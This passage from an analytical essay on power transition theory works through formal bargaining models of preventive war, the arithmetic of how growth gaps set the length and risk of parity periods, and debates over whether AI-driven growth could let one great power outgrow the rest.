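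Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.3 for ten years and then jump to 0.7, and both governments know this. Neither gains from fighting early, since every year of peace gives them an undamaged prize to divide. The declining state attacks in the last year before the jump, so the war follows nine years of peace and begins before the balance of power has changed.

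The results so far assume that after the shift the declining state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands every year and leaves its rival only just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state can expect much less from peace. With the same numbers, the threshold for a one-year shift falls from 0.25 to about 0.013, and even the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 leads to war. A steady rise from 0.3 to 0.7 would have to take about 14 years to be safe, instead of five. The prospect of a very destructive war also no longer rules out an attack, because the rising state can take the savings for itself. Powell makes the general point that a state with more bargaining power has a larger cushion against a shift in power. A dominant state that expects hard bargaining from its successor therefore has more reason to fight than one that expects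 restraint, even if both expect the same military decline.

Powell found that the commitment problem also explains two other kinds of war. The first can occur when attacking first gives an advantage. A government that keeps talking then gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If the governments are patient, war follows when attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than *c* ÷ (1 − *c*), the same threshold as before. The second is a war over something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights or the Czech border defences in 1938. Conceding it makes the next demand harder to refuse. A government can make small concessions peacefully for a long time, but it may choose to fight rather than make a single concession that sharply reduces its chance of winning.

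### Does parity matter?

The formula has no term for equality of power. A jump from a 10% to a 50% chance of winning is more dangerous than one from 45% to 55%, although only the second stays close to parity. Kim and Morrow similarly argued that power transitions are one type of power shift, and that a predictable shift should affect a rising state's demands in the same way whether it takes that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities.

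Suppose, as a rough guide, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined power. A challenger that goes from 80% to 120% of the dominant state's power then raises its chance from about 44% to 55%. Even with no discounting, which makes the condition for war easiest to meet, crossing this whole parity band would cause war only if fighting destroyed less than about 9% of the prize. The rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example would require a challenger to go from 43% to 233% of its rival's power. Near parity, the chance of victory may change more sharply than this rule implies, because a modest superiority can decide a battle. Something like that must be true for parity to be more dangerous than other points, as power transition theory claims.

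Kim and Morrow also object to the idea that a challenger's grievances build up until they cause a great war. They argue that a government should press for change whenever it expects to gain, and that a rival that can see power shifting should make concessions as it shifts, so grievances would be settled gradually. This is a serious objection to Organski's theory, in which challengers tolerate an order they dislike for decades and then fight to overturn it.

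The objection is weaker if leaders are slow to concede. They may not know how little would satisfy the challenger, or may lose support at home for giving up something their country has long held. The statistical association between overtaking and war also suggests that adjustment is not always smooth. Dissatisfaction matters even in Kim and Morrow's own model, where a rising state becomes more willing to fight as the existing arrangement suits it less, as war becomes less damaging, and as its leaders become more willing to take risks.

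### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In these models both governments know how power will change. That is a reasonable assumption for economic growth, which is visible and usually slow, but much less so for a secret weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war come from a government's decision to invest in its military.

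If the rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack should deter the government from making it, so the shift never happens and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, even when the country is not arming. Debs and Monteiro find that such mistaken attacks become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

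In this argument, missing information is again part of the explanation. The commitment problem creates the motive for an attack, and secrecy can lead a government to act on that motive when no shift in power is happening. The source of growth therefore matters, because governments can follow each other's steel output or shipbuilding fairly easily, but progress in military software, including AI, may be harder to judge from outside.

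### Who attacks?

Under the formula, the state whose chances are about to get worse has the motive for war. Dale Copeland defends this view in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that major wars are usually started by a dominant but declining military power. On his account, Germany fought in 1914 mainly because its leaders expected Russia to overtake it. By that reasoning, the United States would be the country more likely to start a war today if its leaders expected China to take a lasting lead.

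One objection is that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, as Schweller (1992) observes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*. He claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Declining democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on how the challenger was governed. Today's dominant state is a democracy, so this record is relevant, but it is short because few democracies have led the system while a rival was closing in. The invasion of Iraq is a counterexample to Schweller's claim if wars against much weaker states count.

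In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring it indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the government would then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. He did not attack, but the letter shows that a democratic leader can be tempted to. Powell uses it to illustrate how the cost of staying armed can lead to war even if power is not shifting. If states are patient and attacking brings no military advantage, one of them would prefer to fight when their combined military spending, as a share of their combined resources, is higher than the share that a war would destroy. Two states that spent 5% of their output on defence would meet this condition only if war destroyed less than 5% of it, so the motive is weak unless military spending is very high.

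*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 to explain why some declining states attack and others do not. Lee argues that the key factor was the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if its army planned to win by rapid manoeuvre, and the shift passed peacefully if it planned to wear the enemy down. This agrees with the formula, since generals who expect a quick victory expect a smaller *c*. But governments that already want a war may choose a plan for winning quickly, so the strategy could be partly a result of the decision to fight.

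Organski and Kugler argued that the challenger attacks, and in their test it did so after overtaking the dominant state. This is hard to explain with the bargaining model. A state that is still gaining can expect better terms next year without fighting, and after overtaking it is in a stronger position to demand them. The challenger would need some other reason to attack. The dominant state might refuse to concede because its leaders overestimate their strength, in which case the war comes from missing information rather than the shift itself. Or the challenger's leaders might expect their advantage to be temporary.

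The last possibility is close to Beckley's view in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that the most dangerous state is a rising power whose growth is running out. He told Tufts Now that such countries put more money into strategic industries and the military rather than "mellow out", and that Russia did this about a decade before China. High commodity prices paid for Russia's recovery in the early 2000s, until the 2008 financial crisis cut demand. Putin then planned a Eurasian trade bloc, Ukraine resisted joining it, and the dispute led to the first Russian invasion in 2014. In the model's terms, a peaking power has become the declining state, so the same preventive motive applies to a different country.

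The Russian case has another plausible explanation. According to India's World, the political scientist Barry Posen interprets the full invasion of 2022 as a preventive war against a Ukraine that was growing stronger and closer to NATO. In his view, Russia's leaders feared what Ukraine would become and saw a chance to act while their own forces were still strong enough. This explanation could hold even if Russia's economy had not peaked. Because the economic peak coincided with Ukraine's growing strength and ties to NATO, this case does not show which mattered more.

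China's slowdown is also gradual. If its chance of winning a war with the United States fell from 45% to 35% in one year, the left side of the condition would be about 0.07, well below the threshold of 0.25. If the same fall took ten years, the left side would be negative. Under this model, an ageing population and heavy debts would therefore give China's leaders little reason to attack, although a sudden change, such as a large allied build-up around Taiwan, might give them more.

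Beckley's argument is stronger if leaders are protecting their own position. Powell models a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. It may choose war even when a settlement would be better for the country, because its domestic rivals cannot credibly promise it the same share of power in peacetime. A slowdown that made a regime insecure could create this motive without any large shift in power between states. But a war helps a government at home only if the public will support it, and Beckley cites studies suggesting that older populations under financial strain are less willing to support war. He gives present-day Japan and Germany as examples.

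## How growth rates set the length and the total risk of the parity period

A challenger that grows much faster than the dominant state spends fewer years near parity with it. This makes war less likely overall unless the risk in each of those years rises enough to offset the shorter period. The statistical tests could not measure speed, but simple arithmetic can show how the total risk depends on the length of the period and the risk in each year.

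### How long parity lasts

Suppose that a country's power is proportional to its output and that both economies grow at steady rates. Let *g* be the growth gap, written as a decimal, so that a gap of 2 percentage points is 0.02. If the challenger's power is a fraction *R*₀ of the dominant state's today, then after *t* years the ratio is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × *e*^(*gt*).

The challenger enters the parity band when the ratio is 0.8 and leaves it at 1.2, so the parity period lasts

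*T* = ln(1.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ *g* = ln(1.5) ÷ *g* ≈ 0.405 ÷ *g* years.

The table also gives the time a challenger needs to grow from 65% of the dominant state's power to the edge of the band. China is at about 65% in 2026, measured at market exchange rates.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 65% to 80% | Length of the parity period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
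| 30 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

These growth rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment. With ordinary yearly rates, and a dominant state growing at 2%, a 30-point gap would give a parity period of about 1.6 years instead of 1.4. The first 55% of the parity period comes before the overtaking. A wider band would lengthen every period in the same proportion. If parity ran from 70% to 130%, a 2-point gap would keep the two states in the band for 31 years.

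A larger growth gap also brings parity forward. At the 1.7-point gap that the IMF's forecasts imply for 2027, China would enter the band around 2038 and stay in it for about 24 years, assuming prices and exchange rates did not change the ratio. At a 10-point gap, it would enter in 2028 and leave in 2032. The dangerous period would be much shorter, but the two governments would also have much less time to prepare for it.

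A growth gap rarely stays constant for decades, and Organski expected a challenger to slow down as it matured. If China's 1.7-point advantage halved every 8 years, its economy would level off at about 79% of America's, just short of parity. If the advantage halved every 15 years, China would level off at about 94% and stay inside the parity band. The longest parity periods therefore come from a challenger whose growth advantage is fading. The six pairs of this kind in *The War Ledger* all stayed at peace, so such a period may be less dangerous than its length suggests.

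### Is a shorter parity period safer?

If *h* is the yearly risk of war during parity, treated as a continuous rate, the total risk over the whole period is

1 − *e*^(−*hT*).

Suppose the yearly risk of war is 2% and the growth gap is 2 points. The parity period then lasts about 20 years, and the total risk is 33%. The 2% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Houweling and Siccama's figures, spread over 20 years, work out to about 3% a year for overtakings (46% in total) and a little over 1% a year for parity without an overtaking (22% in total).

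The table shows the total risk under three assumptions about the effect of a larger gap: the yearly risk stays at 2%, rises in proportion to the gap, or rises with the square of the gap. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the chance of any actual war.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Yearly risk fixed | Yearly risk proportional to the gap | Yearly risk proportional to the square of the gap |
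|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 15% | 33% | 64% |
| 10 | 8% | 33% | 87% |
| 30 | 3% | 33% | Over 99% |

More generally, if the yearly risk is proportional to the growth gap raised to the power *k*, faster growth lowers the total risk when *k* is below 1, leaves it unchanged when *k* equals 1, and raises it when *k* is above 1. Faster growth therefore makes the parity period safer only if doubling the gap less than doubles the yearly risk.

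The figures at 30 points are not very reliable. Under the square rule, the yearly rate at that gap is 4.5, so war would come after about twelve weeks on average. Governments probably could not decide on a great war and prepare for it that quickly.

The yearly risk of war near parity seems to rise somewhat when the two states' relative power is changing. In Houweling and Siccama's data, pairs whose ranking changed were in more danger than pairs that stayed level, whereas if equality alone created the risk, pairs that stayed level for decades would be in at least as much danger. A fixed yearly risk would make sense if wars came mostly from crises unrelated to growth, such as a collision at sea or a coup in an allied country. Two states that spent twenty years near equality would then face five times as many crises as two that spent four years there.

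A proportional rise is plausible if the danger comes from renegotiating the international order. Suppose that, as the challenger goes from 80% to 120%, the two governments must settle ten disputes over matters such as votes in international institutions, military bases and spheres of influence. If each negotiation has a 4% chance of ending in war, the total risk is about 34%, whether the ten take place over twenty years or four.

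In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about history in general. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They note that if every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. They do not expect an equal speed-up, because people would not think, talk or learn much faster, and many institutions work to fixed schedules.

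Their main illustration is the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". If haste raised the chance of failure in each of the ten negotiations from 4% to 8%, the total risk would rise from 34% to 57%.

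The Cuban missile crisis illustrates the danger of haste, but growth rates do not directly set how long a crisis lasts. Two countries could pass through parity in four years and still have two weeks to settle a particular dispute. The stronger worry is that leaders would have to deal with several disputes at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but think that human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. That risk includes engineered pathogens and other dangers as well as war. Total risk could still fall if the dangerous period shortened by a larger factor than the yearly risk rose.

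Powell's condition has a threshold, which suggests that risk rises suddenly rather than smoothly. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined power, the challenger's chance rises by about a quarter of the growth gap each year near parity. That is 0.5 percentage points a year at a 2-point gap, 2.5 at a 10-point gap and 7.5 at a 30-point gap.

This yearly rise hardly depends on whether the two states are at parity. It is 24.2% of the growth gap when the challenger has 70% of its rival's power, 25% at equality and 24.6% at 130%. This fits Kim and Morrow's view that equality is not special. In their model, war becomes attractive because the two sides evaluate the changing risks differently, and a shift in the expected result of a war does not by itself give either side a motive to fight. If they are right, the edges of the parity band matter little, and leaving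 the band quickly reduces the risk of war by less than the fixed-risk figures imply.

A fast-growing challenger also keeps gaining after it reaches 120% of the old leader's power. With a 30-point gap in growth rates, one that began at 80% would reach about 360% five years later, so adding up the risk only within the parity band leaves out most of the change. This matters more if war follows a shift in power only after a delay of the kind Krainin studied. If the delay were five years, the two states would still be at parity with a 2-point gap, but with a 10-point gap the parity period would already have ended, and a count limited to the band would miss the war.

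### Germany, the United States and Britain

Organski and Kugler's figures for gross national product (GNP), a measure of output close to GDP, show one slow transition and one fast one. Germany's GNP was between 81% and 119% of Britain's at every date they give from 1870 to 1913, and the two countries went to war in 1914. The United States left the parity band within about five years after 1870 and did not go to war with Britain.

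If Germany had risen steadily from 81% to 119% of British output over those 43 years, the growth gap would have been about 0.9 points a year, and crossing the whole band would have taken 45 years. If the United States was level with Britain in 1870, reaching 120% five years later required a gap of about 3.6 points, and crossing the whole band would have taken 11 years. Germany, which passed through parity more slowly, fought Britain and the United States did not, as one would expect if a long exposure is the main danger.

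Applying the three rules to the two cases shows how strongly the cases support that view. The chances below still assume a yearly risk of 2% at a 2-point gap, and they cover 44 years of parity for Germany and five for the United States.

| Assumption about the yearly risk | Chance of war with Germany by 1914 | Chance of peace with the United States | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 59% | 90% | 53% |
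| Proportional to the gap | 33% | 83% | 27% |
| Proportional to the square of the gap | 16% | 72% | 12% |

The observed outcomes are about twice as likely if the yearly risk is fixed as if it is proportional to the gap, and between four and five times as likely as under the square rule. This is only weak evidence for a fixed risk, so someone who began with a moderate belief that fast transitions are more dangerous would have good reason to keep it.

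Even this comparison assumes that Germany and the United States differed only in speed. If American leaders were broadly satisfied with the British-led order, the theory would predict peace at any speed, leaving Germany as the only case for judging the effect of speed.

The contrast also depends on the measure of power. The Belfer Center's manufacturing figures for 1860 and 1913 imply a steady growth gap of 2.9 percentage points a year, which would have brought Germany into the parity band only around 1902. On this measure, the war followed about one decade of parity, not four, so long exposure is a much weaker explanation for it. The two measures differ partly because manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the German economy.

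German rearmament in the 1930s points in the opposite direction. Germany gained on Britain and France in military spending by about 35 points a year between 1933 and 1937, much faster than in either of the earlier transitions, and war followed.

A better test of the effect of speed would compare many transitions and account for military strategy, the three rival explanations Lee weighed against it, and status quo satisfaction. Lee's twelve cases are too few to separate so many influences with confidence, and several probably involve the same countries.

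### How AI could change the ratio

AI could speed up growth in the challenger's economy, the dominant state's, or both, and each case would affect the parity period differently. The examples below start with China's output at 65% of America's and growing 1.7 percentage points faster.

Suppose AI adds 10 points a year to China's growth and nothing to America's. The growth gap would then be 11.7 points, and China would enter the parity band in less than two years and leave it three and a half years later. The total risk would be about 7% if the yearly risk were fixed, 33% if it were proportional to the growth gap, and 91% if it were proportional to the square of the gap. At today's gap of 1.7 points, the same three rules give 38%, 33% and 29%. The choice of rule therefore makes little difference to a forecast based on present growth, but it would make a large difference to one in which China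 gained heavily from AI.

If AI instead added 10 points to American growth alone, China's ratio would fall from 65% to about 28% in ten years, and parity would never arrive. This is the most reassuring result for anyone who accepts Organski's view that preponderance keeps the peace. But it depends on measuring output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is already about 137% the size of America's, so the same burst of American growth would bring the two economies closer to equality. The ratio would re-enter the band from above in about a year and a half and take almost five years to cross it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think Thucydides's Trap could arise if either country clearly overtook the other.

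If AI adds the same number of percentage points to both countries' growth rates, the parity period stays the same length but contains much more economic change. Take a challenger growing at 4% and a dominant state growing at 2%. If AI adds 20 points to each, they grow at 24% and 22%, the gap is still 2 points, and parity still lasts 20 years. But the dominant state's economy would grow more than 80-fold in that time, instead of by half. Those 20 years would bring far more change in weapons, industry and trade. If the risk of war depends partly on that change, the total risk could differ even though the growth gap is the same.

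If AI instead multiplies both growth rates by ten, the two countries grow at 40% and 20%. The gap widens to 20 points and the parity period shrinks to two years, even though AI has raised both growth rates by the same proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that explosive growth could widen the differences between countries' growth rates and shorten the time one takes to outgrow another. They calculate that if American growth from 1950 to 2020 had been about 1.5% a year instead of 3%, the American economy would have ended the period roughly the size of Germany's. With both growth rates ten times higher, the same difference would have built up in seven years instead of 70.

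The remaining possibility is that both countries follow the same accelerating path, with one some distance behind. The follower may copy the leader's technology, or simply start building automated factories later. If it is always *L* years behind, and the leader has grown at an average rate of *r* over those years, then the follower's economy is a fraction

*e*^(−*rL*)

of the leader's. The table gives this ratio for three lags and three growth rates, again using continuous rates.

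| Leader's growth rate | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At the growth rates of today's rich countries, a one-year lag barely changes the ratio between the two countries. At 30% growth, the same lag takes the follower out of the parity band, even though it has the same technology and policies that the leader had a year earlier. The two countries stay at parity only while growth is below about 22% a year with a one-year lag, or about 11% with a two-year lag.

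China starts with a ratio well below 1, but a head start would still matter. Suppose both economies are growing at 3% and one of them moves to 30% growth one year before the other. China's ratio would rise from 65% to 85%, inside the parity band, if China moved first, and would fall to about 50% if the United States did. At 100% growth, a one-year Chinese head start would raise the ratio to about 171%, and China would pass through the entire band in a few months.

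No large economy has sustained growth like this, and economists disagree about whether AI could produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it possible once robots can replace almost all skilled manual labour. They imagine automated factories that can build copies of themselves in two years, with three-quarters of the factories assigned to doing so. The stock of factories would then double roughly every two and a half years, a continuous growth rate of about 28% a year. They suggest that the output of the whole economy might eventually double every few years or even every few months.

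They also give a toy example of growth that keeps accelerating. The follower's economy at time *t* is *e*^(*t*^*n*), where *n* is greater than 1, and the leader is a fixed time *c* ahead on the same curve, so its economy is *e*^((*t*+*c*)^*n*). If *n* were 1, growth would be steady and the ratio between the two economies would stay constant. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader's economy is *e*^(2*t*+1) times as large as the follower's, which is about 2.7 times at time 0, 20 times at time 1 and 150 times at time 2.

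These numbers depend on the choice of *c*. If the leader is only a tenth of a unit ahead, it is about 1.2 times as large as the follower at time 1 and 1.5 times as large at time 2, so the follower stays inside the parity band until slightly after time 1. The example also has no fixed unit of time. If one unit were a decade, the leader in the original version would have a ten-year head start, which is longer than most people would expect a country to keep in AI. The example does show that when growth accelerates, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's grows even if the lead in years stays the same.

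Such a lead need not last, because the ratio depends on how fast the leader is growing and recovers when growth slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial expansion could continue to a very high plateau, since people now produce only about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. If the leader reached that plateau first and its growth dropped back to 3%, a follower one year behind would soon rise from 37% to 97% of the leader's output. The two countries could leave parity during the boom and return to it later with economies many times larger. In the meantime, the leader might use its years of superiority to secure scarce minerals, sites for power generation or resources in space before the follower could compete for them.

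## Whether AI would open large growth gaps between great powers

The growth gap determines how long two states stay near parity, so AI matters to power transition theory mainly if it raises one great power's growth more than another's. The size of that difference depends on how much AI raises growth and how unequally countries share the gain. Even a modest gain could matter if one country got nearly all of it, because China's growth is forecast to exceed that of the United States by only 1.7 percentage points in 2027.

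### How much AI could raise growth

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He combined evidence on which work tasks generative AI can affect with estimates of how much it cuts their cost, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports his finding that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years to total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and put the gain at 0.7 points. Acemoglu's method counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out any gains from new products or faster research. His estimate also depends on how many tasks AI can take on, which has been rising quickly.

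Charles Jones, who wrote the paper with Christopher Tonetti, expects AI to have very large effects eventually but slow ones at first, because he argues that growth is limited by weak links, the steps in a process that hold back all the others. History gives this some support. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones illustrates why with the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

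Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. Suppose machines could do, in unlimited amounts, every task in a group that now accounts for a share *s* of the economy's costs. Output would then grow by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means not very easily. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. Work that a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it would raise output by about 19%. These results depend heavily on *σ*. At 0.75, automating the same third would more than triple output.

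If the 19% gain were spread over ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, which equals China's forecast lead. On this calculation, if the United States automated all its remote work within a decade and China automated none, China would stop gaining on it.

The formula leaves out research, which AI may speed up, leading to more automation. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy with this feedback. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of the American private sector since 1950, and growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as computers have, and growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Incomes then become infinite by about 2060 unless people still have to do some essential tasks, a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy by then. Growth in the fast version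 also starts at 4.2% a year, about twice what the US growth rate has been, so the economy is not yet on that path. Both versions rely on a shaky measurement, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic."

Most economists expect something close to the slow version. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow at an annual rate of 2.5% in 2030, while most official and private forecasts were closer to 2%. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can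 do nearly all industrial work. Their median growth forecast in that scenario was 3.5%. The last ten-year period in which the United States grew faster than that was 1992 to 2001.

The economists pointed out that power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. Some also expected ageing populations and trade wars to offset part of the gain. But they were very unsure about the rapid scenario, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

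A growth forecast of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with robots that can do nearly all factory work. In their review of the theory of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically once machines could do all production, including making more machines, even if people still did the research. The time needed to build and install robots could explain slow growth soon after 2030, but it is a much weaker explanation for slow growth in 2050.

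Other economists think automated research could make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising without limit. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software speeds up work on hardware, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks outweigh the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the same work, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if every sector automates equally.

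Jones, by contrast, thinks that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He and Davidson's group disagree mostly about how fast the last human tasks will disappear. Davidson's group accept that bottlenecks exist but find that they do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people had to go on doing 5% of tasks, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output about 3.6 times, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work. Explosive growth need not be sudden in their model either. Even in the fast version, which has about twice the feedback needed for an explosion, weak links delay it by about 40 years.

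The highest growth forecasts assume that AI will automate its own development first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months and erode checks on power between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Bayesian Investor's reply to Jones, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), also forecasts growth of at least 30%, but by 2040. The blogger expects automation sooner than Jones does and disputes how tightly weak links will limit growth.

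Current data cannot settle whether AI will open large growth gaps between great powers, but they show that no growth explosion has begun. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that American output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. (The 3.6% is the quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is volatile.) Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. This 0.7-point improvement is large, but it began about three years before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of it. AI spending has also supported growth from the demand side. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that the IMF said in October it "remains to be seen" whether this spending would lead to faster productivity growth.

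### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Very fast growth would not open a gap if countries shared it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, one of the economists behind the explosive-growth model, asks whether economic growth alone could instead give the country that leads in AI a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out possible military intervention by other countries.

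Davidson starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, in the form of computers and robots, and use that labour to produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded. He illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows it always grows at a rate of *k* times its current size, so the larger of two economies grows faster. If the smaller one starts at a fraction *R*₀ of the larger, and the larger one's starting size is set at 1, the ratio after *t* years is

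*R*₀(1 − *kt*) ÷ (1 − *kR*₀*t*).

Starting from 65% of American output, China would fall to 48% by the time the American economy had doubled and to 16% by the time it had grown tenfold.

The result favours whichever country is larger, so it depends on how one measures size. China's economy is about 137% of America's at purchasing power parity, and on that measure the same equation would have China's lead growing. The equation describes a future economy and fits the present one badly, since China's economy is smaller at market rates but is now growing faster.

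Davidson then considers several objections. One is that countries trade, so the comparison should be between groups of trading countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give a country that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a small share and its rise took generations. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would not need AI to reach the threshold.

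No country can make everything it needs. The machines and materials for advanced chips come from companies in many countries, and a sudden break in trade might cut output threefold everywhere. Davidson thinks a leading country could accept this loss if its economy were doubling every year, because it would recover quickly. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

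Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. A leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American companies' training methods. He adds that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, made similar systems much easier for others to build.

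AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad. Their systems would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of the world's supply of these is outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers in how to build robots in existing German factories. If several American companies competed for that business, the Germans might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany whoever kept it.

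To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to stop American companies from making such sales, which would reduce American income. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their current chip export controls to keep AGI from authoritarian countries. China and its partners could do the same if they led. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

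Davidson also considers whether members of a bloc would fear setting a precedent by outgrowing everyone else. If 51 of 100 equal members could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face little of this risk because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

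A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled energy production in space could have a far larger economy than any on Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. Even a proportional share would matter, because a country that claimed 90% of them while it had 90% of world output would keep that share after its rivals copied its technology.

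### Would copying keep up?

Critics of Davidson's essay disagree about how much the spread of technology would help the followers, and some think it would hardly help at all. People need months or years to take apart a foreign product, understand it and make their own version. If the leader's progress were a hundred times as fast as today's, the copy would be obsolete before it reached the market. AI systems could also replace the human researchers who now leak secrets or move to rival firms. Davidson answers that followers would have capable AI too, either their own or rented from the leader, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

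The disagreement is about whether copying gets faster as growth speeds up. With growth compounding continuously at 30% a year, a follower two years behind would have only about 55% of the leader's output. If copying became ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about ten weeks and the follower would have about 94%, the same as with a two-year lag at 3% growth. AI designers working from a finished product ought to have an easier job than its inventors did, which supports Davidson's view. But factories, permits and customers may not speed up with the designers, and a follower whose AI was much weaker than the leader's would copy more slowly.

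Other critics think he underestimates the followers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait a few months and sell to a rival. Governments could also tax robots and factories on their own soil, whoever designed the technology. And if software progress levelled off before the leader had built most of the new factories, the followers would have time to catch up.

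Another objection is that outgrowing the rest of the world might not bring a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, but nuclear weapons prevent the United States from imposing its will on Russia. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, but that would be a military change that economic size alone would not bring about.

### Ding's case for wide adoption

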